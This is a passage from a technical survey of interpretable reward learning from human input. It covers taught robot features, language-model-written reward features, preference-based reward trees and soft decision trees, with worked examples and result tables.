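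The third row is worse, because the robot was confident and wrong. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the laptop feature explained them well. Other people took paths that ignored the laptop, and pooling all the demonstrations brought the confidence back down. Pooling only works if the demonstrations are varied enough to separate the two features. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps their biggest limitation and expect it to get worse as the robot's set of possible rewards becomes more flexible, because some wrong reward will then fit almost any single demonstration. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose their movements, so a low confidence value is a good reason to ask the person what is going on.

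### Teaching the feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when the estimate of β falls below a threshold. The person then teaches the missing feature by guiding the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start with the cup above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels safe, then repeat from other heights and in other directions. Each recorded movement is called a feature trace. The person doesn't have to supply numbers, but they can mark a trace as starting or ending partway along the feature's scale.

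A small neural network φ learns to map a state to a feature value. Training again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature values of two states in place of the returns of two clips. The formula gives P(s above s′), the probability that state s has the higher value.

The loss has two parts, and a constant λ sets the balance between them:

L = −Σ log P(s above s′) − λ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

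The first sum runs over pairs of states from the same trace, with s the earlier one. The penalty is larger when the network gives the later state the higher value. These pairs order the states within each trace but don't relate one trace to another, so the second sum pairs the starting states of different traces, and also their final states, which should have equal values. The penalty for such a pair, before multiplying by λ, is smallest (1.39) when the two values are equal and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2.

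One trace yields a lot of training data. In the later experiments, traces averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 ordered pairs. Once the network is trained, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the push it could not explain to update that weight.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, tested six features on a real arm:

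- height above the table
- how far the cup tilts from upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that had moved since training
- closeness to a person, with a wider zone in front of them than at their side
- passing over or between two objects

The researchers compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 arm positions, many far from the traces. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. With ten, the network matched most features closely but learned only the general shape of the remaining one. It also performed poorly when its input included both positions and orientations, because the two were spuriously correlated in the data. The researchers therefore gave it one or the other, so a person still had to decide which measurements might matter.

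Twelve novices then taught three of the features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to an untrained network's. However, all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, whereas a user dissatisfied with a robot's behavior would have to work that out first.

The main comparison was with a neural reward trained on demonstrations, which must learn the features and their relative importance at the same time. When one feature was missing and an expert taught it, the repaired reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. This was also true when novices taught the features, even though the neural reward was trained on expert demonstrations on the real arm.

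Building a whole reward from taught features was harder. When an expert taught the features and the true reward used only height above the table, the neural reward led to equally good behaviour. When the true reward used two or three features, the reward built from taught features did better. For three features, the expert gave 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, while the neural reward was trained on 30 demonstrations, each about twice as long as a trace. When novices taught every feature, the taught features had no reliable advantage over the neural reward. This result probably understates what novices could do with a real arm, because they had to drag a simulated one with a mouse, but it also suggests that errors in several taught features add up.

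Some features don't suit the method. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and that traces are a cumbersome way to teach a hard limit, where the value jumps instead of changing gradually.

### Features built by machine

Programs can also build features without a teacher, usually by combining simpler ones. Bobu and colleagues describe two early examples. Ratliff and colleagues (2007) trained regression trees on hand-made base features to distinguish expert trajectories from others. Levine and colleagues (2010) joined simple integer features with "and". In the ball-throwing task, a feature such as "long throw and close to a basket" might have picked out the more distant basket, which none of the original features did alone. Levine's method suits worlds with discrete states. Ratliff's can handle larger worlds but does much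 worse than later methods when the demonstrators aren't experts. A person can read these features, but neither method can supply a missing measurement. For example, no combination of the cup's distances to the table and the laptop gives its distance to a person who might stand anywhere.

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write and revise the features. The model receives a description of the task, the simulator's code with its list of state variables, and pictures of a demonstration, and it writes the features as a Python function. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then fits the weights and trains a policy. The program compares the policy's feature totals with those of the demonstrations, and the model uses the differences to revise its features. Fitting the weights separately makes sense because language models are good at guessing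 which features might matter but poor at working out how much.

Chen and colleagues tested this on nine simulated robots, using five demonstrations for each from trained programs rather than people. They compared it mainly with Eureka, in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights. The table shows four of the tasks. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better. "First draft" means features that the model never revised.

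| Task | Fitted to raw state | Eureka | ELEMENTAL, first draft | ELEMENTAL | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 0.88 | 6.88 | 5.05 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 3.65 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Arm opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 0.02 | 22.97 | 23.70 |

The revisions clearly matter, and on the cabinet and hand tasks the first draft was useless. Across all nine tasks, ELEMENTAL beat Eureka by an average of 42%. That average includes one task counted as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced working code, and excluding that task lowers it to 35%. The scores are the best of three runs. To test whether the model was just reproducing memorized published rewards, Chen and colleagues changed the Ant task by reordering its measurements, weakening gravity, or asking for backward running.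 ELEMENTAL's lead grew from 23% on the original to between 34% and 65% on the altered versions, which suggests that memorization helped Eureka more. Both methods used GPT-4o, a model well behind current ones, so their coding errors are weak evidence of what is achievable now.

The signal that drives the revisions compares totals only for features that the model has already written, so it can miss a feature that is absent. If the model has no feature for distance to the person, a robot can pass too close to the person and still match the demonstrations on efficiency, table distance and laptop distance. The totals then agree, and nothing prompts a revision. Even when the totals differ, the features may not be the cause, because a poorly trained policy can also produce a mismatch.

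ELEMENTAL also relies on a simulator that provides every relevant variable. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that on real robots these variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable, and that a reward written as code is only as reliable as the variables it uses.

### Missing, or on the list but undetermined

A feature can be on the list and still have the wrong weight because the person's data contained little information about it. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee might watch the laptop carefully but forget about the distance to their own body. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) call such a feature underspecified in *Asking Smarter Questions*. To repair it, the robot needs better data about a feature it already has rather than a new feature.

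The detection method comes from an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), and relies on how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose the car's owner from the previous section drives the same route five times, keeping clearance between 0.78 and 0.82 while speed ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. The owner is evidently controlling clearance. Speed either doesn't matter or didn't get enough attention. Variation alone isn't enough to tell which, so a language model reads the task description and removes features that look irrelevant. Low variation can also be misleading, because on an empty road clearance would barely vary even if the driver never thought about it.

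In the earlier paper, the robot explains in words which features it is unsure of and asks for new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues object that this burdens someone who has already struggled to demonstrate those features, so they use preference comparisons instead. Before asking anything, the program keeps what it learned about the weights of the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the underspecified ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads to pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the underspecified features, because their weights are the most uncertain. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

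In simulation, the edited beliefs improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13% after five questions, compared with standard question selection. In a study with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest. In simulations where only one feature was underspecified, explanations helped at first but later hindered learning, because answers about one feature in isolation don't show how to trade it off against the others.

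In the human study, the program was given the underspecified features, so the study tested its questions but not its ability to detect those features. If the program wrongly labels a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified, it discards a good weight and has to relearn it from the answers.

None of this can find a feature missing from the list, which Merker and colleagues assume the designer has supplied. Consider two paths that match on every listed feature, except that one passes close to the person and the other doesn't. The program can't distinguish them, so it scores the question comparing them at zero bits of information and will choose any question with a higher score instead. Yet a consistent preference between two such paths would be strong evidence that a feature is missing. A designer who suspects a gap could ask such questions deliberately.

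### Is a neural feature with a name still readable?

After a repair by feature traces, the reward might be −10 × closeness to laptop − 10 × height above table. This formula is less readable than it looks, because "closeness to laptop" is now a network with two layers of 64 units and about 6,000 parameters. The name describes what the teacher meant, which may differ from what the network learned. If every trace happened to tilt the cup as it moved away from the laptop, a network given both position and orientation could respond to the tilt. Bobu and colleagues had trouble with correlated inputs, so this risk is real.

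Such a reward isn't readable in Lipton's strictest sense, which requires that a person can step through the whole calculation. It comes closer to the looser sense, in which each part has a meaning, as long as somebody checks that the meaning matches the label. A single feature is much easier to check than a whole neural reward because a person can infer from its name how it should behave. The output of a laptop-proximity feature, for example, should fall as the cup moves away from the laptop and stay the same when the cup tilts. Bobu and colleagues plotted their features over the arm's workspace and showed novices similar plots of the features they had taught. But a two-dimensional plot of a function with 27 inputs has to average over most of them, so it can hide errors in unusual positions that a trained agent may reach.

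The researchers could measure the errors in all six taught features because each had a known formula. Closeness to the laptop, for example, is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance, or zero if that is negative. When someone can write such a formula, or check one that a language model has written, code is the better choice because a reader can see that it doesn't depend on tilt. Taught features are most useful when nobody can write the formula, but then their errors can't be measured this way.

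## Growing a reward tree from preference comparisons

A weighted sum needs an extra feature to reward speed on an empty road and penalize it near other cars. A reward tree can do this with speed and clearance alone, by testing clearance first and then speed separately on each branch. It can also represent a sharp limit, such as a minimum altitude, with a single test. Like a weighted sum, though, it can only use features the designer has listed.

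Fitting a tree is harder than fitting weights. A program can improve weights in small steps because each step slightly changes every prediction, but a small change to a threshold usually has no effect because it moves no data point into another leaf. People also compare whole trajectories, while a leaf has to reward a single step. Bewley and Lecue use four stages: rate each trajectory, spread its rating over its steps to set the leaf values, add tests, and prune. Bewley and colleagues later revised the method, and their biggest change was to how the program chooses tests.

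### From comparisons to leaf values

The rating stage estimates a return for each trajectory from its wins and losses in the comparisons, ignoring what happens inside the trajectory. In the original version, people answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and the program converts their answers to probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Thurstone's model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but older and based on the normal curve, then converts each probability into a gap between two returns, so a probability of 0.9 becomes a gap of 1.28. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with full confidence. No three returns fit these answers exactly, because gaps of 1.28 from A to B and from B to C would put A 2.56 ahead of C. The program uses the least-squares fit, which is 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C.

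The revised version uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Bewley and Lecue had tried it but abandoned it because it put most trajectories close to zero and a few outliers several orders of magnitude higher. A single wrong answer could also reorder the whole ranking. But Bewley and colleagues found that switching to it made little difference. Part of the disagreement may be due to the algorithms that Bewley and Lecue tried, which normally estimate the exponential of the return and so stretch the top of the scale.

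The comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the designer has to choose it. Bewley and colleagues shift the returns to be all positive or all negative. This matters when a run can end early, because positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the run, while negative rewards encourage it to finish. In their aircraft-landing task, ending early was generally a sign of success, so they made the rewards negative.

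For any given tree, the value of a leaf is then

r = Σ nᵢ × (gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

where gᵢ is the estimated return of trajectory i, Tᵢ is its length in steps, and nᵢ is the number of steps it spends in the leaf. Every step gets an equal share of its trajectory's return, and the leaf's value is the average share of the steps inside it.

Suppose trajectories A and B have ten steps each and estimated returns of 10 and 0. Each step of A is then worth 1 and each step of B is worth 0. A test divides the steps between two leaves. The left leaf contains eight steps from A and two from B, so its value is 0.8. The right leaf contains two from A and eight from B, so its value is 0.2.

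| Trajectory | Steps in left leaf | Steps in right leaf | Estimated return | Return predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2 |

The tree ranks A and B correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 3.6. Both leaves mix steps from A and B, so averaging puts the leaf values only 0.6 apart instead of 1. A also spends just six more steps than B in the better leaf, which makes the gap 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. With a cleaner test that put nine of A's steps and one of B's on the left, the gap would be 6.4.

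Averaging pulls the value of a shared leaf towards the middle, while a leaf that only good trajectories visit keeps its full value. The gaps between leaves therefore shrink by different factors, which can change the best policy, though uniform shrinkage would not. This makes the tree more reliable for ranking two leaves than for estimating how many steps in one are worth a step in the other.

Leaf values of 1.33 and −0.33 would reproduce the returns of 10 and 0 exactly. Bewley and Lecue tried such exact fitting, again by least squares, and found it brittle. Suppose A spends one step in the left leaf and nine in the right, while B spends all ten in the right. The only exact solution gives the left leaf 10 and the right leaf 0, so a single step gets all the credit for A's success. Averaging is much more cautious, giving the left leaf 1 and the right leaf 0.47.

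### Choosing the tests and pruning them

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step, the program tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at thresholds taken from the recorded data, and keeps the best split. The original and revised methods use different criteria to choose it.

Bewley and Lecue minimise the variation inside the leaves. They measure it by summing, over all steps, the squared difference between a step's share of its trajectory's return and the value of its leaf. In the example, the single leaf has a value of 0.5 before the split, and the total is 20 × 0.25 = 5. After the split, the total is 3.2. This is the classic method for growing regression trees, so fast software for it already exists. However, the method scores a split by how well the leaves match the estimated returns, not by whether the tree agrees with people's comparisons.

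Bewley and colleagues count the comparisons that the tree gets wrong, with ties counting as wrong. Before the split, both trajectories have a predicted return of 5, so there is one error. After the split there are none, so growth stops. The variance method would keep adding tests, because they could still reduce the 3.2. In the aircraft experiments, trees grown by variance tended to expand quickly at first, while those grown by counting errors expanded more gradually.

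Choosing splits by counting errors also produced better agents. Bewley and colleagues measured how much true reward an agent lost by training on the tree instead of the true reward, as a share of what a random policy would lose. On their three aircraft tasks, the median loss fell from 28% to 12%, 13% to 4%, and 6% to 5%, though neural rewards did better still. They also tried choosing splits by the Bradley-Terry penalty, which accounts for how confident each prediction is, but this was much slower and more prone to overfitting.

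Because the program adds one test at a time, it can miss a pair of tests that are useful only together. If neither test reduces the number of errors alone, a program that chooses tests by counting errors will stop before adding both.

Pruning then removes tests one by one until a single leaf is left, and the program picks the tree from this sequence with the lowest value of

prediction error + α × number of leaves

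The size penalty α sets how much accuracy an extra leaf must add. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses α = 0.005 and stops growth at 100 leaves. If the error is the share of comparisons that the tree gets wrong, each extra leaf has to correct more than 5 comparisons in every 1,000. Pruning can help even with α = 0, because a test that reduced errors when the program added it may have no effect, or even increase errors, once other tests are in place. Bewley and Lecue used α = 0.01 with a different measure of error. They found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to α, so the choice of α may explain why a tree has nine leaves rather than twelve.

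### Collecting comparisons while the agent learns

The four stages can run once on a fixed set of recordings, or repeatedly while an agent trains on the latest tree and produces new trajectories to compare. Bewley and Lecue kept the existing tree and extended or pruned it after each batch of answers. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in poor early choices, since a bad test near the top affects everything below it, so they regrow the whole tree each time. The tests still tend to change less over time, because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the data.

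Bewley and Lecue also choose which trajectories to compare. Each leaf has a variance as well as a value, so the program can calculate an optimistic return for every trajectory, two standard deviations above the estimate. It favours pairs with high optimistic returns. This picks out trajectories whose returns are uncertain and lets the person correct any overestimates. It also focuses the comparisons on good versus very good behaviour, which an agent needs to get beyond mediocre performance.

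New trajectories need more comparisons than old ones, which have had longer to accumulate them. For 600 comparisons over 100 training runs, with a batch after every ten runs, the schedule has 5 comparisons in the first batch and 115 in the last.

### Four tasks, with an oracle and with people

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks. Pendulum is the rod-swinging task from the section on weighted sums. In LunarLander, the agent must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. FoodLava is a small maze with a lava region to avoid and a food region to reach. In RoboCar, a car must drive around four obstacles to a goal that moves between runs. The experiments used 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which Bewley and Lecue estimate would take a person about an hour.

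The experiments on fixed recordings used trajectories saved from a "pilot" agent trained on the true reward. An oracle compared pairs of these trajectories, and a new agent trained on the resulting tree. A second version of these experiments used answers from 62 survey participants, each of whom judged ten pairs of looping videos per task. In the remaining experiments, the learning agent supplied the trajectories, and either an oracle or one of the authors compared them.

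| Task | Oracle, pilot's recordings | 62 people, pilot's recordings | Oracle, agent's own trajectories | One author, agent's own trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Matched the pilot | Slightly below the oracle | Slightly better than on recordings | Not tried |
| LunarLander | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the oracle | Slightly worse than on recordings | Crashed at first, then nearly matched the pilot |
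| FoodLava | Slightly below the pilot | Failed to reach the food | Slightly better than on recordings | Stopped short at first, then nearly matched the pilot |
| RoboCar | Matched the pilot | Failed | Slightly worse than on recordings | Not tried |

The oracle results show that a small tree can carry enough information to train an agent on all four tasks. They are less informative about learning a reward from scratch, because the recordings came from an agent that already had the true reward. Bewley and Lecue call the pilot agents somewhat contrived. Outside an experiment, nobody would have such an agent, so the recordings might contain little good behaviour to compare.

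With people's answers, the method succeeded on two of the four tasks. These were the tasks that participants ranked as easier to judge, though four tasks are too few to be strong evidence of a link. None of the trees learned from people contained a test on an action, so their rewards depended only on the agent's position and motion.

The FoodLava failure follows from the leaf formula. Most of the pilot's trajectories that entered the top third of the maze went on to the food, so they did well in comparisons. Their steps on the way to the food got the same credit as their steps at the food, so the tree gave a high reward to the whole top third. The agent solved most of the maze and then had no reason to go further.

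### Reading the RoboCar tree

The RoboCar agent sometimes drove to the goal, but at other times it didn't try to and seemed only to stay near its starting line. Its tree is short enough to check one rule at a time. The program applies a row of the table only if no row above it applies.

| Condition | Reward | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1.16 of the goal | Highest of all | Sensible |
| Within 5.84 of the goal | Small and positive | Sensible |
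| More than about 1.65 to either side of the starting line | Negative | Wrong, since the goal may be to one side |
| Goal more than about 124° away from the direction the car faces | Positive | Backwards |
| Anything else | Negative, in two leaves that divide at a bearing of −39° | No known reason for the division |

Bewley and Lecue trace the third rule to the way runs begin. The car always starts facing right, which makes a goal on the right easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead. Steps away from the starting line came mainly from failures, and the reward for staying near the line is therefore a case of causal confusion.

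The fourth rule comes from the obstacles. Many successful runs began by turning away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many failed runs drove straight at the goal, got stuck and spent a long time facing it. Suppose that, while still far from the goal, a successful run worth 1 per step spends 30 steps facing away from it and 10 facing towards it. A failed run worth 0 per step spends 10 steps facing away and 150 stuck against an obstacle, facing the goal. The leaf for facing away is then worth 30/40 = 0.75, and the leaf for facing the goal 10/160 = 0.06. These averages are correct for these steps, but they wrongly give a higher reward for facing away from the goal.

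A test for touching an obstacle would have separated these runs better, and contact was one of the measurements. Bewley and Lecue are unsure why the program didn't use it, and suggest that people may not have marked down collisions consistently. The missing-feature checks in the previous section would not help with this, because the feature was available.

Biased recordings can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle compared trajectories from the same pilot agent and the resulting tree trained an agent that matched the pilot. The survey also differed from the oracle experiment in using human judgement and in choosing pairs at random. Its organisers updated the tree only after all the answers were in, whereas the oracle experiment updated the tree ten times and used it to pick informative pairs. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

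The tree also shows how training went wrong. By about episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid the penalty for leaving the starting line, which reduced its exploration. It settled for the moderate reward for facing away from the goal. Its visits to the goal rose slowly, peaked around episode 700 of 1,000, and then declined. Bewley and Lecue picked out two episodes from late in training that were both in the top 10% by the learned reward. In one the car reached the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. The difference was obvious from a list of the leaves each episode visited, but not from the total scores.

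They made this diagnosis after the agent had failed, so it does not show that they would have caught the problem in advance. Still, a rule that rewards facing away from the goal is much easier to notice than the missing position test in the CartPole tree, because the reader only has to check whether each rule makes sense, without having to think of a rule that should be there.

### Rewards frozen too early

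A different problem appeared when one of the authors gave the preferences during training. In the first attempts, Bewley and Lecue stopped asking for comparisons after 100 episodes and left the tree unchanged after that. The agent's score on the tree stayed high while its true reward gradually fell.

In FoodLava, the leaf with the highest reward covered the food but extended beyond it, so the agent sometimes stopped at its near edge, short of the food. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, so the agent descended fast and crashed. Bewley and Lecue call such rewards "loose". The rewarded region includes some wrong behaviour as well as the right behaviour, and further training leads the agent to whichever part is easiest to reach.

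To remedy this, they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. In FoodLava, they asked questions during the first 300 of 400 episodes instead of the first 100, and in LunarLander during 190 of 200. When the agent began to stop short of the food, the person could now see this and prefer a trajectory that reached it. The new FoodLava tree kept its highest reward inside the food region. The new LunarLander tree penalised falling faster than 0.55 (in the simulator's units) and rewarded a slow descent. With these trees, both agents nearly matched the pilot.

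This is encouraging, but each task was repeated only once, by a person who had designed the method and seen the first attempt fail. The LunarLander agent also had only ten episodes left after the tree stopped changing, so it had little time to find any remaining looseness. The FoodLava agent had 100, so its result is better evidence that the fix lasts.

A FoodLava tree trained on oracle preferences closely matched the boundaries of the true food region. The region begins at 8 on both axes, and the tree's best leaf began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically. The program reached these thresholds by splitting a leaf, merging it again and then splitting it at a better threshold as more answers arrived. The finished tree had nine leaves, although the true reward needs only four. The extra leaves probably reward progress through the maze, because steps on the way to the food belong to successful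 trajectories. That may make learning easier, but it also means that readers can't assume every leaf reflects what the person wanted.

### Tracing a leaf back to its comparisons

A leaf's value is an average over recorded steps, so a reader can trace it back to the comparisons behind it. The steps in the leaf show which trajectories contributed and how much weight each had. Each trajectory's estimated return comes from the comparisons it won and lost. To find out why one leaf has a lower value than its neighbour, a reader can look up the comparisons between trajectories that visited one and trajectories that visited the other.

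For the low-altitude leaf in the aircraft-chasing tree described earlier, the low-flying trajectory had lost every comparison. Bewley and colleagues suggest looking first at its losses to poor trajectories. Such a loss suggests that the low-flying trajectory did something seriously wrong, while a loss to an excellent flight could have many causes.

The same tree has a leaf that gets its value from a single step. That step came from one of the ten best of the 200 trajectories, so it received a large share of a high return, even though the aircraft was more than 73 units from the one it was chasing and the ideal distance was 20. Counting the steps behind each leaf easily reveals such faults, and a leaf with very few steps is suspect whatever its value. The smallest distance that the tree tests is 43.3, so it also cannot express the ideal of 20. Bewley and colleagues think there may have been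 too few comparisons that depended on this distinction, and that choosing comparisons more carefully could supply them.

Tracing can show which evidence produced a reward, but not whether that evidence supports the rule. The four low-flying trajectories lost their comparisons as whole trajectories, so their low ratings would have spread to every leaf they visited. The rule was right in this case, because the true reward had a penalty of 100 for flying below 50. But the backwards rule in the RoboCar tree would also trace back to genuine comparisons, won by trajectories that spent time facing away from the goal. To tell a right rule from a wrong one, the reader needs to watch the trajectories or ask for new comparisons in which only the suspect feature differs.

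### Trees for choosing among options

*DT-PBO* (2025) also learns a tree from comparisons, but the person compares fixed options, such as dishes on a menu, and the aim is to find their favourite with few questions. Some earlier methods trained a tree to predict the winner of each pair, which leaves no overall score for each option. DT-PBO scores every leaf, so a reader can see which kinds of option the person likes best.

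The program chooses tests by a consistency score, which is the share of comparisons in which the winner falls on the right and the loser on the left, minus the share in which they fall the other way round, ignoring the sign. A test that always separates the winner from the loser in the same direction scores 1. If, in ten comparisons, a test puts the winner on the right and the loser on the left seven times, reverses them once, and leaves both on the same side twice, its score is |0.7 − 0.1| = 0.6.

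When choosing further tests, the program drops the eight comparisons whose options the first test separated, because that test already accounts for them. Only two are left to guide the rest of the tree. Comparisons therefore run out quickly, which keeps the tree small without a size penalty. However, a dropped comparison may still contain information about the lower branches, especially when the first test only partly explains the preference.

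Once the tests are in place, the program fits all the leaf scores together, using every comparison between options in different leaves and pulling the scores towards zero. It also calculates how uncertain each score is and uses this to choose the next question. This calculation ignores any uncertainty about the tests themselves.

DT-PBO outperformed two Gaussian-process methods on three of eight artificial test functions with two to six inputs, roughly matched them on three, and did worse on two smooth ones. It ran 10 to 400 times faster, but it performed poorly on smooth functions with more than about seven inputs, which is a concern for control tasks with dozens of measurements. On real sushi rankings, it correctly predicted 88.8% of held-out comparisons, compared with 89.5% for a Gaussian process.

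In DT-PBO, each option belongs to one leaf, so comparing two options means comparing two leaf scores. The hardest part of learning a reward, which DT-PBO avoids, is that a trajectory passes through many leaves and a person who prefers it doesn't say which of its steps were good. DT-PBO could score whole trajectories from summary features, such as average speed, but those scores would not show how well the agent was doing at each step.

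DT-PBO's way of fitting the leaf scores might still carry over. Bewley and Lecue tried a similar fit with TrueSkill, a system that rates video-game players from the results of team matches. They treated leaves as players and trajectories as teams, weighting each leaf's contribution by the time spent in it. For a fixed tree, this gave robust and plausible rewards, but rerunning it for every candidate test would have taken too long. DT-PBO chooses its tests with a score that is quick to compute and fits the leaves jointly only once the tree is complete. A reward-tree program could likewise grow the tree with simple averages and refit the leaves once at the end. The rewards would then be somewhat harder to trace, because each leaf's value would depend on all the others.

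Reward trees have not developed far beyond these methods. Decision-tree rewards go back at least to Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists as earlier work. Kalra and Brown replace the separate stages with a tree that gradient descent can train as a whole. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, adds a way to explain agents that plan ahead with a model of their environment, but still lists better tree-growing algorithms and thorough user studies in real settings as future work. The published aircraft experiments all used oracles, so the human evidence for this method is still limited to the 62-person survey and the runs in which one of its designers gave the answers.

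## Training a differentiable tree on images

The tests in Bewley and colleagues' trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each uses a single feature. They suit a short list of measurements, but in a camera image the features are pixels. An axis-aligned test on an image can only check whether one pixel is brighter than some value, and a handwritten 1 shifted slightly left covers different pixels. A tree would need a huge number of tests to recognise a stroke wherever it might fall.

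Each test in Kalra and Brown's tree uses a weighted combination of all the pixels. The design comes from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which used it to classify images. The tree needs no list of features, and gradient descent can train all its tests at once, so they don't have to be added one at a time.

### How the tree computes a reward

Each test gives a probability of going left:

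p(left) = σ(β(w · x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x lists the brightness of every pixel, w holds one weight per pixel, and b shifts the boundary. The designer sets β, which controls how sharply the probability changes at the boundary. A large β gives nearly every image a probability close to 0 or 1. With a moderate β, a small change to any weight slightly changes the rewards, which gradient descent needs to make progress.

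An image reaches every leaf to some degree. Its probability of reaching a particular leaf, P(leaf), is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there. Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. For a class leaf, the designer lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an interpolated leaf, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a value in between. If q stands for a leaf's learned probabilities and R for the designer's list (or the minimum and maximum), the soft reward is

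r(x) = Σ P(leaf) × (q · R), summed over all leaves

Training adds up the soft rewards along each trajectory and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Afterwards, the designer can switch to the hard reward, which uses only the most likely leaf. An interpolated leaf returns q · R, and a class leaf returns its most probable reward.

Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness (1, 0.5, 0), and β is 1. The tree has three tests, A, B and C, with B on the left branch of A and C on the right.

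| Test | Weights | b | w · x + b | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 2) | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | (0.5, −1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| C | (2, 1, −3) | −0.3 | 2.2 | 0.90 |

The four interpolated leaves have learned values between 0 and 3.

| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Value | Contribution to soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left, B left | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
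| A left, B right | 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 2 | 0.54 |
| A right, C left | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| A right, C right | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 |

The soft reward is 0.99. The hard reward is 0, because the third leaf is the most likely. A reader who follows the more likely branch at each test would go left twice and expect a reward of 1, so even the hard reward is easy to misread when the two branches at a test are almost equally likely. Raising β to 10 mostly removes these differences. The soft reward becomes 1.10, and the hard reward and the branch-by-branch reading are both 1.

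Frosst and Hinton preferred the hard output for explanations. In a tree of depth 4, the four tests on one path can explain that output, whereas the average involves all 15 tests. Averaging was only marginally more accurate in their classifiers.

### CartPole, where a heatmap shows everything

The CartPole tree described earlier was of this kind, with three tests, four class leaves and possible rewards of 0 and 1. Kalra and Brown fitted it to 2,000 comparisons. Agents trained on its hard reward earned the perfect score of 200 from the usual start, while those trained on its soft reward averaged 191. Agents trained on a small neural reward averaged 156, but three of the ten seem to have lost skills they had already learned. Their interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 180. The tree's lead is therefore probably due more to these agents' unstable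 training than to a better reward.

When the cart started at the edge of its permitted range, agents trained on the soft reward failed like the others, averaging 8.8. The interquartile mean for the neural reward was also 8.8.

The tree had only two inputs, position and angle, so a heatmap could show each test's result for every combination of the two. Before training any agent, Kalra and Brown used these heatmaps to spot the missing boundary on the cart's position, their first example of silent misalignment.

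They attribute the missing boundary to biased data, but the tree was also too small. Each test divides the plane of positions and angles along a straight line, and each leaf is bounded by only two such lines. The permitted region is a rectangle with four sides, so better comparisons alone could not have made this tree correct. The neural reward had no such limit and still failed, so the biased data would have been enough to cause the problem.

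*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar discovery in a tree that chooses actions instead of scoring them. The tree always reached the goal of a small maze, but its tests showed that the agent was just following the wall and avoiding lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. As with CartPole, the people reading the tree had a good idea of what to look for, since the maze was designed to expose this kind of mistake.

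### Digits on a grid

For a first test on images, Kalra and Brown built grids in which each square shows a 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digit. The digit's value is the true reward, which the reward model must infer from comparisons of paths across the grid. The table gives each agent's return as a percentage of the best possible return.

| Digits | Tests in tree | Class leaves, soft | Class leaves, hard | Interpolated leaves, soft | Interpolated leaves, hard | Neural reward | Random policy |
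|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 7.4 |
| 0–3 | 3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| 0–9 | 15 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 7.9 |

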